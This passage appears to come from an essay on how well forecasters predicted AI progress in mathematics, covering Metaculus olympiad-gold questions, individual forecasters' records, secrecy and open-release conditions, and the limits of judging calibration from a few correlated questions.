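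Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 shows that people can allow for such methods. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, estimated what each might add, and assumed that only some would arrive, though most did. He left out that larger models usually train on more data too, and concluded that a forecast should always keep some room for "other" causes. On another benchmark, a set of exam questions called MMLU, the result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so both results were well within the expected range.

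The kind of system that succeeded first at the olympiad was unexpected, but that explains only part of the forecasting error. Lean provers, which most people in 2022 expected to come first, also improved faster than forecasters thought they would, and one helped Google DeepMind come within a point of gold in 2024.

### Open release and secret work

The Metaculus question requires an open-source AI, a condition that its short title, "AI Wins IMO Gold Medal", leaves out. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 models didn't meet it. An openly released model reached a gold-level score by July 2026, so the condition accounts for at most about a year of the error and leaves more than six years unexplained. It also can't explain Christiano's 8%, because his terms didn't include it.

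Metaculus forecasters eventually expected a requirement of open release to add only about a month. At one point, the site listed two olympiad questions beside stanulamstan's *How many gold medals will the United States win* (2021), with median dates of August 2026 for an open-source AI and July 2026 for any language model the public could use.

People inside the laboratories were surprised too, so secret work is not a good explanation for the surprise. In 2021 Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's olympiad team, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed that score in 2022. When Wei joined OpenAI, he also thought IMO gold in 2025 was very unlikely.

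About two months before the 2025 contest, Wei's teammate Noam Brown offered to bet a colleague that OpenAI's model would win gold. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown recalled that the colleague saw "really no chance" but would have wanted 2-to-1 odds, which imply a chance of up to one third. The colleague declined because betting would be bad for morale.

According to Wei, the ideas behind the model had come together only about six months before the interview, and the final push lasted a couple of months. So there was no secret olympiad model in 2022 for outsiders to miss. Secrecy better explains errors in forecasts from the spring and early summer of 2025, when OpenAI's team had seen early results that the public hadn't.

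### Whether forecasts from 2025 and 2026 did better

Short-range forecasts of benchmark scores improved. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was off by less than one percentage point on FrontierMath and was nearly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, and 7 points too high on a programming test.

The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI soon announced that its o3 model had reached about 24%. Some participants answered after that, which gave them a much better starting point for their forecasts. Cotra answered about a week before the announcement and underestimated the FrontierMath score, but overestimated the scores on most of the other benchmarks.

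Forecasts for olympiad gold were closer too. Around the start of 2025, the median Metaculus date for an open-source AI was April 2026, with the middle half of forecasts running from February 2025 to March 2028. An open model's gold-level score by July 2026 falls well within that range. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) at one point had a median of December 2025. Forecasters later moved it to July 2026, the month Claude Opus 5, which anyone can pay to use, scored full marks. Both questions had a short horizon by then, so an error of many years was no longer likely.

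People's forecasts were worse for research mathematics. After the 2025 contest, the Sequoia interviewer asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later, and Wei answered that they were "still very far away". He reasoned that research problems take people about 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, and that the prize problems have taken whole lifetimes. Wei was right about the year he was asked about but wrong about "very far away", because OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem fourteen months after the contest.

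His colleague Sheryl Hsu came closer, writing in July 2025 that it would not be surprising if models were deriving new theorems by the next year. Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same difference between contests and research. The 80% forecast for the hardest IMO problem came true in July. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which reviews all ten predictions as of August 13, describes mathematics as "well ahead of my predictions". By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. But some readers doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write a paper by itself. Cotra judged the research prediction ambiguous, though beaten "in spirit".

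Cotra's total loss on the two mathematics forecasts is 0.64 bits if the paper counts as a no and 2.64 bits if it counts as a yes. Someone who said 50% to both would lose 2 bits.

### What calibration can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 8% of the events they call 8% likely happen, about 80% of those they call 80% likely happen, and so on. Nobody can test this with one event, or even five. If Cotra's five 80% predictions for 2026 were independent and perfectly calibrated, there would be a 33% chance of all five coming true, a 41% chance of exactly four, and a 26% chance of three or fewer. Almost any result would therefore be compatible with good calibration.

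Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but their forecasts don't show which answers are more likely to be yes.

The evidence is weaker still when the questions are related. The 2022 tournament included questions on the olympiad and three AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. AI did better than expected on all four. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome, then the chance of all four outcomes under two assumptions.

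| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| All four, if linked as closely as possible | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models could raise all four scores. If the questions were linked as closely as the probabilities allow, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, and four results are too few to determine it. Epoch AI noted the same problem in the 2025 survey, where scores on different benchmarks tended to rise together.

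The choice of questions can also distort a record. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the olympiad because it was where he disagreed most with Christiano's estimates. A bet chosen that way is more likely to involve a person's worst forecast than one chosen at random.

Across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. A simple rule that extended the current trend also beat the typical individual, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

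The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term forecasting scores and their views of the long-term risks from AI and other causes. A good score on olympiad dates is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for the end of the century to believe.
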